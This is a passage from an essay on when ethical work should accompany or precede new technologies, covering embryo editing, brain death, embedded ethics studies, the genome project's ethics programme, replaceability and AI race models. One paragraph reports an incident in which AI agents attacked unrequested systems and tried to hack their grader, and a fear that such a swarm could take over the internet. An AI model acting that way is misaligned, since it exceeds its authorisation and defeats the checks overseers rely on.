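At levels 1 to 3, nobody knows whether or how the technology will work, so predictions about its effects are mostly guesses. Ethicists do better to study the hopes and promises made for it, the people who make them, and the concepts it might upset. De Jong calls this meaning-oriented ethics. At levels 4 to 6, ethicists can use prototypes to start assessing likely consequences, which de Jong calls outcomes-oriented ethics. From level 7, the technology is in or near real use, and ethicists should focus mostly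 on consequences. For example, an embryo laboratory with an unreliable technique would start by asking what counts as a disease and who decides, while a clinic with a tested technique would need to ask how often it makes unintended changes and who will follow the children's health.

De Jong applies the scale to quantum technologies, which rely on how matter behaves at the atomic level. Quantum computers are at the low end, while quantum sensors are much closer to use. Yet the ethical literature focuses on what the computers might do and somewhat neglects the sensors.

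De Jong thinks one exception may be justified. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects digital data, and researchers and government agencies are already preparing replacements that it could not break. They are changing the design of one technology to prevent harm from another that does not yet exist. Making the quantum computer more adaptable would not help, because the threat comes from its core capability.

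The ventilator is a problem for de Jong's scheme. De Jong counts the analysis of concepts as meaning-oriented work and expects such work to matter less once a technology is in use. Hospitals had been using ventilators for years before the hardest question about meaning, whether the patient was dead, came up. Ethicists who had turned entirely to studying consequences would have been poorly prepared to answer it.

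Lazar sets the limit of useful foresight differently, at the "technological horizon". This is the boundary of the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well, given what they now know about AI and the society that will use it. Within it, ethicists should ask what dangers and opportunities would arise if today's systems acquired some plausible new ability while institutions stayed roughly as they are, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. For example, if large platform companies control AI agents that can carry out long tasks unsupervised, those agents will tend to concentrate power further. That is a reason to design them differently now, even if they arrive later than expected or other forces counteract the concentration of power.

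Lazar argues that such work is especially worthwhile when progress is fast, a discovery can reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and someone has the means to influence them beforehand. Speculating beyond the horizon is generally a bad strategy, because it seldom recommends a specific action and better evidence usually makes it redundant.

This partly supports the learning premise. As engineers learn what a system can do, the horizon moves outwards and ethicists can say more. Lazar puts even AI that transforms every sector of society inside the horizon, because it will probably resemble current systems and come from the same companies. That judgement also depends on the rest of the world looking much as it does now when such AI arrives, which becomes less certain the faster AI changes it.

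### When extra time is useful

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has used a version of the learning premise to say when a developer should slow down. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception, so using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He now wants developers to slow down, and thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

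In the earlier calculation, waiting for a study that might fail was worthwhile only if the chance of an answer was above 25%. Amodei is in effect saying that the chance was too low in 2023 and is now high enough. That is plausible for technical questions about how capable models behave.

The argument is less convincing for moral and political questions. Amodei also says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slowing down would give it more time for the necessary public deliberation. But citizens could have started discussing in 2023, without any better models, who should control such systems and what work people want to keep for themselves. Anthropic was also building and selling models throughout the period in which Amodei says a slowdown would have been pointless. That doesn't make his claim false, but it is a reason to be cautious about an argument that the right time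 to slow down comes only after one has caught up.

### Knowledge that needs no prototype

An advocate of putting ethics first can reply that people already have a great deal of moral knowledge that they didn't need technology to acquire. Nobody had to build a ventilator to know that surgeons must not kill one patient to save another. Smith and Hunt argue against editing embryos partly on the grounds that few parents need it medically, and a more accurate editing tool would not change that.

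The usual answer is that people may know a principle without knowing how to apply it. The surgeons in Virginia could not determine from the rule against killing patients whether Bruce Tucker was alive. This is a fair answer for hard cases, but it does not cover cases where it is already clear how a principle applies. In those cases, ethical work need not wait for the technology, and if the principle condemns a use outright, building the technology will not change that conclusion. Some ethical work should therefore come first even if the learning premise is true.

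### When the first mistake is final

People cannot learn from a mistake that leaves them no chance to do better. If an embryo edit goes wrong, the child lives with the result and may pass it on. Collingridge would have sided with the objectors here, since Genus and Stirling report that he thought society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps.

Defenders of parallel work answer that the learning can happen before the final step. Scientists can edit cells in a dish, and AI developers can test weaker models. How much this helps depends on whether the lessons carry over, and Amodei's remark about bacteria is a reason to worry that they won't. Developers may not learn anything about dangerous models by testing ones too weak to do harm.

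A model strong enough for developers to learn from can also be dangerous. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, and developers learned from it. But Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. If so, developers have little time to learn from such failures before they cause serious harm, and faster development reduces that time.

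Croy argues that the ability to correct mistakes is not worth keeping at the expense of everything else. The mistakes may turn out to be trivial, and when a problem is urgent, as the search for an AIDS treatment was, it can be reasonable to accept less control. The objection is sound, but it means that the right amount of control depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be. In heritable genome editing and very capable AI they could be severe, which favours a lot of caution.

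### Learning or corruption?

Concepts may get worse when people adapt them to a technology. If people redefine death because hospitals need beds and surgeons need organs, they may only have found a more comfortable description of what they already wanted to do.

The history partly supports this charge. *Death and organ donation* (2009) recalls that the philosopher Hans Jonas challenged the redefinition of death in the late 1960s. Jonas did not object to switching off the ventilator of a patient whose coma was truly irreversible. Doctors could therefore have freed the beds by letting such patients die, without first declaring them dead. In 1976 the Quinlan case established in American law that someone acting for a patient could have life-sustaining treatment stopped. This largely removed one of the two practical reasons for the new definition, but the need for organs remained.

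Defenders of the concept of brain death dispute the alleged motive for it. The neurologist Eelco Wijdicks studied the historical documents and concluded that transplantation was not the main reason for introducing the concept. Even *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers*, a paper that opposes the concept, reports his finding. This only partly answers the charge, because saving money and hospital beds is also a practical motive.

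A stronger reply is that a concept with doubtful origins may still be a good one. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, argues that a new concept such as brain death can guide people only if they connect it to the underlying moral considerations. Halsband proposes doing this through reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. One useful check is whether the concept would still seem right if nobody needed organs for transplant. The lawyer Alexander Capron and the physician and bioethicist Leon Kass did something similar in 1972, when they drafted a statute on death that did not mention organ donation, so that the same standard would apply to everyone.

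The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues offered a reason that could pass this check. They held that all death is the death of the brain, because the brain integrates the functions of the whole body. Nair-Collins and Miller now dispute whether a body without a working brain has lost that integration. The two sides are arguing about whether the reason is true, which is better than arguing about whether hospitals find the definition useful.

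Reflective equilibrium has a weakness here, because the technology may already have changed the judgements that people start from. Doctors have trained around ventilators for seventy years and may find brain death obvious because they are used to it. A record of what people thought beforehand, and why, would help, as would having some ethicists work at a distance from the laboratory. For embryo editing, researchers could record now which conditions parents and doctors regard as diseases. If clinics later offer to correct short stature, people could compare that record with the views held then, and ask whether any change came from learning something new about being short or from clinics having a treatment to sell.

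## How parallel work is done, and what it has achieved

Public funders have paid for ethical work alongside science since at least 1990, when the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA, began with an ethics programme. Ethicists have since worked in individual laboratories too. The methods differ in who asks the questions, but ethicists seldom have the power to stop a project.

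### Four methods

Jongsma and Bredenoord list six ingredients of ethics parallel research, which a project can mix in different amounts. The ethicist disentangles the debate by working out who has a stake in the technology, what each side is arguing and where people use the same word for different things. This work begins early, while the design can still change. The ethicist joins the team and follows the experiments, and also interviews or surveys the people who will use the technology. Patients and members of the public help to decide what is researched and how. The analysis covers "soft" impacts, such as effects on identity and relationships, as well as "hard" ones like cost and physical risk.

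One of Jongsma and Bredenoord's examples is a biobank that stores organoids, small organ-like tissues grown from a donor's cells. Ordinary consent works badly there because nobody can tell donors in advance how researchers will use tissue that may grow without limit and become commercially valuable. In interviews, donors with cystic fibrosis described the organoids as both closely and distantly related to themselves. One proposed answer is "consent for governance", in which donors learn how the bank governs itself and the bank takes on lasting duties, such as protecting donors' privacy and sharing benefits. Jongsma and Bredenoord admit that this kind of early work relies heavily on scientists' willingness to let outsiders influence "their" technology.

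Several organisations usually share the work on a new technology. In a method from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, an ethicist looks for the moral issues by starting with the engineers and scientists in this network. The Delft group judges a network partly by whether it includes the people it should. It also looks for second-order learning, in which people question the values and assumptions behind their work instead of only getting better at what they were already trying to do (first-order learning). The members may disagree about what makes someone responsible for a problem, provided they all accept a fair procedure for deciding who will deal with it. Because the issues come up among people who are making design decisions, the discussion can affect those decisions at once. But engineers may overlook a problem that affects people outside the network, so the method depends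 heavily on how inclusive the network is.

In midstream modulation, an outsider joins a laboratory and questions researchers about their decisions one at a time. "Midstream" means the research stage, after the funding decision and before any regulation of the product. Erik Fisher developed the method during a three-year laboratory study. For each decision, the outsider and the researcher discuss the opportunity (what the researcher has to decide), the relevant considerations, the alternatives and the likely outcomes. Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, gives the example of a student who decides not to repeat a test. The student may first mention time and money, then the supervisor's expectations, and then how well scientists ought to verify a result.

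Embedded ethics, which McLennan and colleagues proposed for AI development in 2020, usually involves closer collaboration on the product than midstream modulation, in which an outsider mostly asks questions. *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024) describes ethicists, social scientists, lawyers and engineers working as partners throughout development. They look for problems in the daily work and design the responses together, so an embedded ethicist can propose a new part for a machine.

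### What researchers changed

Schuurbiers tried midstream modulation with eight doctoral students in molecular biology, at Delft in autumn 2008 and at Arizona State University in spring 2009. Four had regular conversations with Schuurbiers, who spent 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory during a 12-week study. The other four served as controls and gave interviews only at the beginning and end.

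Many of the changes were practical. One student found a calculation error and partly credited having to explain the work to an outsider. Another saw from a diagram of the project how many lines of research were running at once, and decided that some had to be dropped. In one group, Schuurbiers noticed people opening cupboards in the gloves they had worn to handle a harmful chemical, and mentioned it at a laboratory meeting. This led to a heated argument about safety rules. A few days later, several members had started wearing their lab coats, which hardly anyone had done before.

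The conversations also reached larger questions. One student had to choose between a human gene and a mouse gene for insertion into a microorganism, and had discussed only technical factors with the supervisors. The student told Schuurbiers that the mouse gene felt "safer", partly because using the human one would "put a piece of human in a micro-organism". They then discussed whether it matters where DNA comes from and how scientists should respond to public concern. The student had already chosen the mouse gene by then, and the conversation did not change that decision, but it brought out a moral reason that had played a part in it.

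Schuurbiers values such discussions mainly for the reflection itself and warns against generalising from so few people. The paper quotes some of the controls' opening interviews but doesn't compare how the two groups' answers changed over the 12 weeks, so readers can't tell how much the students would have changed without an ethicist.

A more recent study has a similar problem. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, used the method with five early-career scientists and engineers on a large German project. One left after five weeks for lack of time, so the analysis covers the other four. Each had 12 weekly sessions and answered the same interview questions before and after, and there was no control group.

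All four participants broadened their idea of who had a stake in the research. One looked for ways to make a product cheaper, and another started a redistribution of project money within a research group. A third at first saw public engagement as lost laboratory time, but by the end planned to take part in the institute's open day. That participant had meanwhile received "very nice reflections from the public", which could explain the change at least as well as the sessions do. Yaddanapudi and two colleagues, including Fisher, who invented the method, acknowledge that they cannot neatly separate its effects from ordinary professional development. They also warn that whoever asks the questions may steer towards the topics most likely to produce reflection.

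Together, the two studies followed eight researchers closely to the end. They make it plausible that regular questions from an outsider get scientists to notice things, and that some then change small parts of their work. The learning premise also requires that the resulting technology be better for the people it affects, which neither study measured.

### Four years with a care robot

Breuer and colleagues report that their work led to a change in a machine. From 2020 to 2024 their team, which included ethicists, social scientists and legal scholars, worked inside a robotics project at the Technical University of Munich. There, 19 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers under six senior scientists were developing GARMI, a humanoid robot for the care of older people. Two of the robotics researchers were also full members of the embedded team, paid from its grant. The team met every week, and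 its funding came from the Bavarian Institute for Digital Transformation rather than the robotics project.

The embedded social scientists soon criticised how the engineers dealt with nurses and other care workers. The engineers said they wanted feedback, but spent much of their meetings trying to make people accept the robot. They showed videos, explained that there was nothing to fear and had people practise with a robot arm. The social scientists argued that engineers would learn little about nursing this way, and organised a workshop in which three robotics researchers and three nursing experts built Lego models and discussed what values should govern a care robot.

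The most concrete result came from a study that all the disciplines designed together. The legal scholars raised the issue of accountability if the robot harmed somebody. Investigators would need to reconstruct what had happened, so the engineers proposed a data recorder. Discussions with care workers and members of the public then led the team to require that the record be understandable without technical training. Their recorder stores as little data as possible and comes with a tool that displays events visually, so that a nurse or an older user can take part in an investigation.

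The learning premise predicts this kind of exchange, but this is only one case, reported by the participants themselves, and there was no similar robot project without ethicists to compare it with. Breuer and colleagues also note that a common complaint about the field is "a certain silence" about its practical effects on technology.

The project was also limited in what it could question. The ethics team arrived two years after the robotics project started, and by then its aims were set and engineers were working on the first prototype. In the group discussions, members of the public kept leaving the prepared scenarios to talk about superintelligence or robots replacing nurses altogether. The robotics researchers saw this as a setback because it did little to help them design an assistant. But whether robots should replace nurses is a reasonable question about a care robot, and the study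 had no way to take the answer into account.

### A code without a colleague

An easier way to bring ethics into technical work is to give developers a written code. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of a professional body, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as its lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was built on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most drawn from real dilemmas developers had posted online.

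The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that reduced their emissions only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code and 21 of the 56 who had not were willing to write software to evade the tests.

The experiment measured what people said they would do, offered only two courses of action besides "unsure", and was too small to rule out a modest effect. Studies of codes in other professions have had mixed results, with several finding fewer unethical choices. McNamara and colleagues also did not test parallel work, since nobody discussed the decisions with the participants. Their result is evidence against relying on a document in place of an ethicist.

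In response to a follow-up question, 19 of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from seeing how their own decisions resemble notorious ones. Alternatively, students who follow such news may be more careful to begin with.

### Five percent of the genome budget

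The Human Genome Project tried parallel work on a far larger scale. In October 1988 James Watson, its first director at the US National Institutes of Health, announced at a press conference that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the institutes' share was 3% at first and reached 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the other American partner, set aside 3%. In 1993 Congress required the institutes' genome centre to spend at least 5% on this research. Jean McEwen, one of the research programme's directors, said the programme began "almost as an afterthought" (National Human Genome Research Institute, 2014).

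By the end of the 1999 financial year, the genome institute had spent more than $58 million on the programme and the Department of Energy had spent $18.2 million. Most of it went to grants for outside researchers to study matters such as privacy, insurance and genetic testing. The funding continued after the project ended. According to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), the 5% came to $23.53 million in 2023, which implies about $447 million for the other 95% of the institute's external research budget.

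Boyer and McEwen, who directed the programme, describe its achievements in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*. In 1991 the programme funded seven studies of screening for carriers of a cystic fibrosis gene. The results informed a national conference in 1997, and two medical colleges then used the conference's recommendations in their guidelines. Early research on genetic discrimination helped prepare the way for a federal law against it in 2008. Other scientists had dismissed some early projects on editing inherited genes as fanciful, but that work now informs the debate about CRISPR. This last example gives some support to putting ethics first, since the researchers did useful work long before CRISPR existed.

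The ethicists also changed the genome project at least once. In 1995 it emerged that most of the DNA for the first reference sequence would come from a single person. The scientists saw no great problem, because they had removed the donor's name. Some ethicists objected that if the name came out, the donor and the donor's relatives could face discrimination. The project's staff then worked with scientists on new rules for recruiting donors and obtaining their consent, so that the DNA would come from a more varied group. Boyer and McEwen concede that this arguably slowed the research. They call it the programme's first direct contribution to the scientists' daily work, and it came about five years after the programme began.

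The funding did not make the ethicists independent. A working group of outside experts helped steer the programme, and in early 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest at what she saw as interference in the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy". An official review then recommended moving policy work to a separate committee at a higher level of government, and the group had dissolved by 1997.

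Andrews's temporary replacement, the sociologist Troy Duster, called the split of 95% for sequencing and 5% for social consequences absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?" An equal split would have paid for ten times as many studies of social consequences, but it would not by itself have obliged anyone who sequenced DNA to act on them.

### Capture and publicity

An ethicist who needs a laboratory's goodwill may gradually adopt its point of view, or keep quiet to stay welcome. Schuurbiers describes the embedded scholar as a guest whose criticism must not disrupt good relations, and who has no authority in a serious moral disagreement. Breuer and colleagues review the experiences of embedded researchers, some of whom called their own position "deceptive" because they avoided raising problems openly for fear of damaging their research. Others felt pressure to supply material for grant applications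 and to help bring the technology to market.

Capture can also affect which questions get asked. Boyer and McEwen report the complaint that the first list of topics for the genome project's ethics programme left out whether the project deserved so much public money. Critics compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a chicken coop, while some scientists called the programme welfare for bioethicists. Complaints from both sides do not show that the balance was right, since the ethicists could have cost too much and also been too reluctant to criticise the project.

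Ethics can also serve as publicity. Boyer and McEwen say Watson's announcement may have been a shrewd way to protect the project's funding, though they leave his motives open. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) cites critics who regard the many published AI guidelines as marketing or a way to avoid regulation. It also describes a study of three Finnish health-care start-ups whose staff sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way to deal with them. One interviewee said the staff's responsibility was to keep "the project on schedule".

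Practitioners know these objections, and Jongsma and Bredenoord raise two of them against their own method. They want embedded ethicists to disclose who pays them, and suggest involving an ethicist from outside the project for specific recommendations. They also see parallel research as an addition to the older kind of ethics, in which a critic outside the project may conclude that nobody should build the technology.

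Schuurbiers argues that outside criticism often has little effect because scientists regard social and ethical questions as peripheral to their work. The students became willing to discuss their values only after the conversations had also helped with their experiments. Breuer and colleagues similarly credit years of small joint projects, including a shared stand at a trade fair, with building the trust that the robot study needed. Their criticism of the engineers' meetings with nurses shows that people friendly with a project can still criticize it. But the engineers could accept this criticism of how they consulted people and still keep their robot. A finding that threatened the project would be a better test of independence.

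Separate funding, as in Munich, is a good partial remedy. It protects an ethicist's salary, but not the laboratory access that the ethicist's research depends on. It also leaves career pressures in place. The doctoral students in Munich found the joint work harder to justify as their degrees advanced, because universities gave them little credit for it.

### Who can say no?

Seeing a moral problem is of limited use to people who cannot act on it. McNamara and colleagues recall that engineers at Volkswagen objected to the cheating software, but only to their managers, and the cars went on sale. Other researchers estimated that the cars' extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States alone. An ethicist working alongside the engineers could have told them little they did not already know.

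Corrêa and colleagues contrast software with medicine, where ethics committees oversee practitioners and a doctor who behaves badly can lose the licence to practise. Developers need no licence in many countries, and their professional bodies cannot stop them from working. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that ethics needs the support of law. The comparison is fair, but ethics committees typically judge a plan before the work starts, and research in a new field often departs from its plan. Parallel work is meant to address this weakness.

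The Max Planck Society's *Embryo model ethics beyond box-checking* (2026) reports a proposal that might combine ethical review before research with ethical work alongside it. Scientists can now grow embryo models from stem cells, and these increasingly resemble human embryos. An international group of scientists, ethicists and lawyers wants continuous ethical discussion during this research, with regulators and the public taking part. The group presents this as a practical way to carry out the repeated review and approval that the field's international guidelines recommend. The discussion could lead to a refusal if approval really does come up for renewal as the models change. Otherwise, it would improve scientists' conversations without affecting their permission to continue. This is still only a proposal, and nobody has evaluated it.

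Researchers might be less open with an embedded ethicist who had a veto. The student with the mouse gene spoke freely to someone who could not harm the project, and might have said much less to an inspector. It is probably better for the ethicist in the laboratory to report to an outside body that can act on the findings. Researchers would still have some reason to be guarded, but the person they spoke to would not be the one ruling on their work.

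Ethical work runs in parallel with technical work when its findings can change a project's budget, design or schedule. The Munich recorder was a change of design, and the new rules for DNA donors changed how the genome project obtained its material and perhaps how fast it went. In both cases the scientists agreed to the change. A laboratory that edits embryos could commit itself before it knows whether it will like the findings. It could forbid any pregnancy until it has set aside money to follow the children's health. It could also agree that, if interviews show that would-be parents misunderstand the risks, the first treatment will wait until an outside committee is satisfied that they understand. Each commitment could delay the laboratory by months, and its competitor is only a year behind.

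## When does someone worse take the place of those who wait?

If its competitor is a year behind, the embryo laboratory may lose nothing by spending six months on safeguards, but if it stops for two years, the competitor may get there first. The rival premise is a claim about the difference that holding back would make, so the staff have to compare what would happen if they held back with what would happen if they carried on. If a reckless competitor would open its clinic on the same day either way, it has not taken anyone's place, however much harm it does.

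Displacement can be full, partial or delayed. Suppose the laboratory would have treated a hundred families next year. Displacement is full if the competitor treats all hundred next year, and partial if it treats sixty while the other forty use donated eggs. It is delayed if the competitor treats all hundred, but five years later. The rival premise is that others will build the technology "anyway, and soon", which amounts to full displacement or a short delay. A five-year delay would give the laboratory's ethicists much of what they wanted from waiting.

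It also matters how much worse the replacement is. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the standard example of replaceability. A charity worker saves ten lives a week, but the person who would otherwise have had the job would save nine, so the worker makes a difference of one life a week. The same reasoning applies to harm. If the competitor is only slightly less careful than the laboratory, even full displacement does little damage.

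### What decides how much is displaced

A single competitor may run out of money or never get the technique to work. But if each competitor has a 30% chance of succeeding within two years, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%.

The leader's head start largely determines the length of any delay. If the second laboratory is a year behind and learns nothing from the first, the first can postpone the technology by about a year, or for longer if the second has been copying its published results. A lead is also less secure in an unpredictable field. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this for two countries by dividing the leader's advantage by the level of technological uncertainty. When advantage and uncertainty are equal and neither country races, the leader wins 73% of the time. If the uncertainty is four times as large as the advantage,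 the leader wins only 56% of the time. That leader has less to lose by pausing, since it might well have lost anyway.

Scarce talent limits displacement. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* argues that in a competitive market, one more person entering an occupation adds between zero and one jobs. The newcomer lowers wages very slightly, which leads some employers to hire more people and some other workers to leave. If employers and workers respond equally strongly to wages, the newcomer adds half a job. By the same reasoning, a person who leaves removes half a job, and others fill the other half.

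The fraction of a job that one more entrant adds varies greatly between occupations. Britain has a nearly fixed number of training places for barristers, so an applicant who withdraws changes only who gets the place. At the other extreme, an employer that can't find enough suitable people may leave the post empty. 80,000 Hours guesses that one more entrant adds less than half a job in banking, where workers can easily move to other industries, and between half a job and one job in charities, where people strongly prefer to stay. These are guesses because economists have few estimates for particular industries. An embryo laboratory could probably replace a receptionist in a week, but perhaps not the one embryologist who can make the technique work.

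A laboratory that closes also releases its staff and investors. If they go to the competitor, the closure may shorten the competitor's delay. The competitor gains less if the best people leave the field because they share the laboratory's doubts.

The last factor is whether the first success excludes later ones. A company that wins a patent may keep others out for years, and some people expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain a permanent advantage. Fertility clinics are different, because a careful clinic that opens early doesn't prevent a reckless one from opening later.

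### The chain behind one replacement

In his thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) criticises what he calls the Simple Analysis, which compares a person only with whoever would have had the job instead. A replacement who takes the job leaves a gap elsewhere, and the person who fills that gap leaves another. Todd calls this the iteration effect. His Sophisticated Analysis adds up the consequences of every step in the chain.

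Suppose a careful embryologist turns down a job at a clinic, where she would have caught ten serious errors a year, and her replacement catches six. On the Simple Analysis, her refusal means four more errors a year go uncaught. But the replacement would otherwise have worked for a hospital's safety board and caught five errors a year, and the board's next choice catches only three, so the total rises to six. Meanwhile, the embryologist goes to work for a regulator and catches eight errors a year, where the next candidate would have caught seven, so the total falls to five. That candidate must also find another job, which starts a second chain. A chain ends when a post stays empty or goes to someone who would not otherwise have done comparable work.

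The later steps can reverse the result. If the clinic hires its replacement from an even more reckless clinic that then can't fill the vacancy, the embryologist's refusal may reduce the total number of errors. In an early article, *The replaceability effect*, 80,000 Hours mentioned such chains but judged their effects small in banking, because so many similar people compete for the jobs.

Todd, who helped to start 80,000 Hours, later apologised in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* because the organisation had sometimes given a misleadingly simple picture of replacement, in which a worker's direct effect was typically close to zero. He pointed out that an employer may find nobody else at the same salary, and that its first choice may be much better than its second. Even if half of the harm would have happened anyway, the other half may still be a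 lot. Anyone who relies on the rival premise therefore needs to know something about the particular rival and where its staff and money would come from.

### Adding a rival to the calculation

In the earlier example, acting at once was worth 20 and waiting for a study was worth 50. Suppose there is a chance *d* that a rival takes the irreversible step before the study is finished. If the rival does, the study still reduces the payoff by 10.

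If the rival acts as blindly as we would have, its step has an expected value of 20, which leaves 10 after subtracting 10 for the study. Waiting is then worth 50 × (1 − *d*) + 10 × *d*, or 50 − 40*d*, which is more than 20 if *d* is below 0.75. Waiting can therefore be right even if a rival is more likely than not to act first.

If a worse rival's step is worth −50, perhaps because the rival would ignore basic safeguards, being beaten leaves −60 after subtracting 10 for the study. Waiting is then worth 50 − 110*d*, which is better than acting at once only while *d* is below about 0.27. But if the rival's step would be worth at least 30, because it would use what the study had found so far, waiting is never worse than acting at once, even if the rival is certain to get there first.

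If the rival has a 3% chance of acting each month, these thresholds mean that a study taking 45 months is still worth waiting for when the rival is no worse than we are. If the rival's step is worth −50, the study must finish within ten months. People deciding whether to wait therefore need an honest estimate of how bad the rival is as well as how fast. A laboratory that thinks poorly of its competitors will find a reason to hurry even if they are far behind.

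All this assumes that acting first keeps the rival out. Suppose instead that the rival acts with the same probability *d* whether we act or wait, and that its action subtracts 50 from whatever we achieve. Acting at once is then worth 20 − 50*d* and waiting is worth 50 − 50*d*, so waiting is better by 30 however likely the rival is to act. If several actors can use a technology side by side, a reckless rival is a reason to hurry only if acting early changes what the rival does, for instance by taking its customers or setting a standard it must follow.

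### Well-meaning actors who go ahead by mistake

The less scrupulous rival need not have bad motives. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting and "a touch of home". Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and stripped large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a problem that arises even when everyone cares only about the common good.

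Suppose *N* actors can each take a harmful step, and each independently has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten actors and a 10% chance each, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The most optimistic actor decides whether the step happens, even though the average judgement may be quite accurate. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

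This supports the rival premise, because when many actors are capable, one of them may well not wait. But it is also a warning to the actor who goes ahead, who is disproportionately likely to be the one who made the mistake. A laboratory that is alone in wanting to proceed should ask whether the others know something it doesn't.

The displacement argument can make the problem worse. In the example, each laboratory can calculate a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will go ahead. That is below the threshold of 0.75 for a rival who is no worse, but far above the threshold of 0.27 for one who is worse. If each laboratory believes that the others would do the work badly, each has a reason to act first. All ten then go ahead, even if they are in fact equally careful, and the 65% chance of a harmful step becomes a certainty.

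Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. The actors can share their evidence, or hold a vote and respect the result. If they cannot communicate, each can ask what it would think if its own estimate were the highest in the group. In one version of the model, where the typical error is as large as the typical value at stake, each of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54 times the typical value. With four actors, each one's estimate should exceed the typical value itself.

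Actors who make this adjustment largely escape the curse. For this reason, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action as such. The objection is sound in theory, but it requires actors to notice that they are in such a situation and to know roughly how many others are in it.

The 65% figure assumes that the laboratories make errors independently. If their errors come from the same misleading study, so that either all ten make the mistake or none does, the chance that somebody goes ahead is only 10%, though a vote would then not catch the error. Self-interest raises the chance, because a laboratory that could make a fortune may overestimate the benefit to everyone else.

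Caution can go wrong in the same way. If ten actors must all agree before a useful step is taken, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the step fails about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also address the objection that whistleblowers, scientific dissidents and others who defied their contemporaries did a great deal of good. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have offset an excess of deference in the past. Neither reply shows how much deference is right in a given field today. The principle of conformity is most convincing for steps that are hard to reverse.

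### A race between teams

Rivals in a race may take fewer precautions to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this for teams trying to develop the first powerful AI, although the model fits any technology with a large prize for being first.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can still win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's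 success no better than a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher risk of disaster if it wins. These balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. With *μ* at 1.5 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

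Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* still at 1.5, the chances of disaster are:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
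| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they can make the race safer if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. When teams know only that, the weaker ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

The danger is greater when teams know something about capability than when they know nothing. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team can take full precautions only if it is far enough ahead. If the second team is close, the leader cuts its precautions until the second no longer thinks competing is worthwhile. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the enmity between the teams and on how much skill matters.

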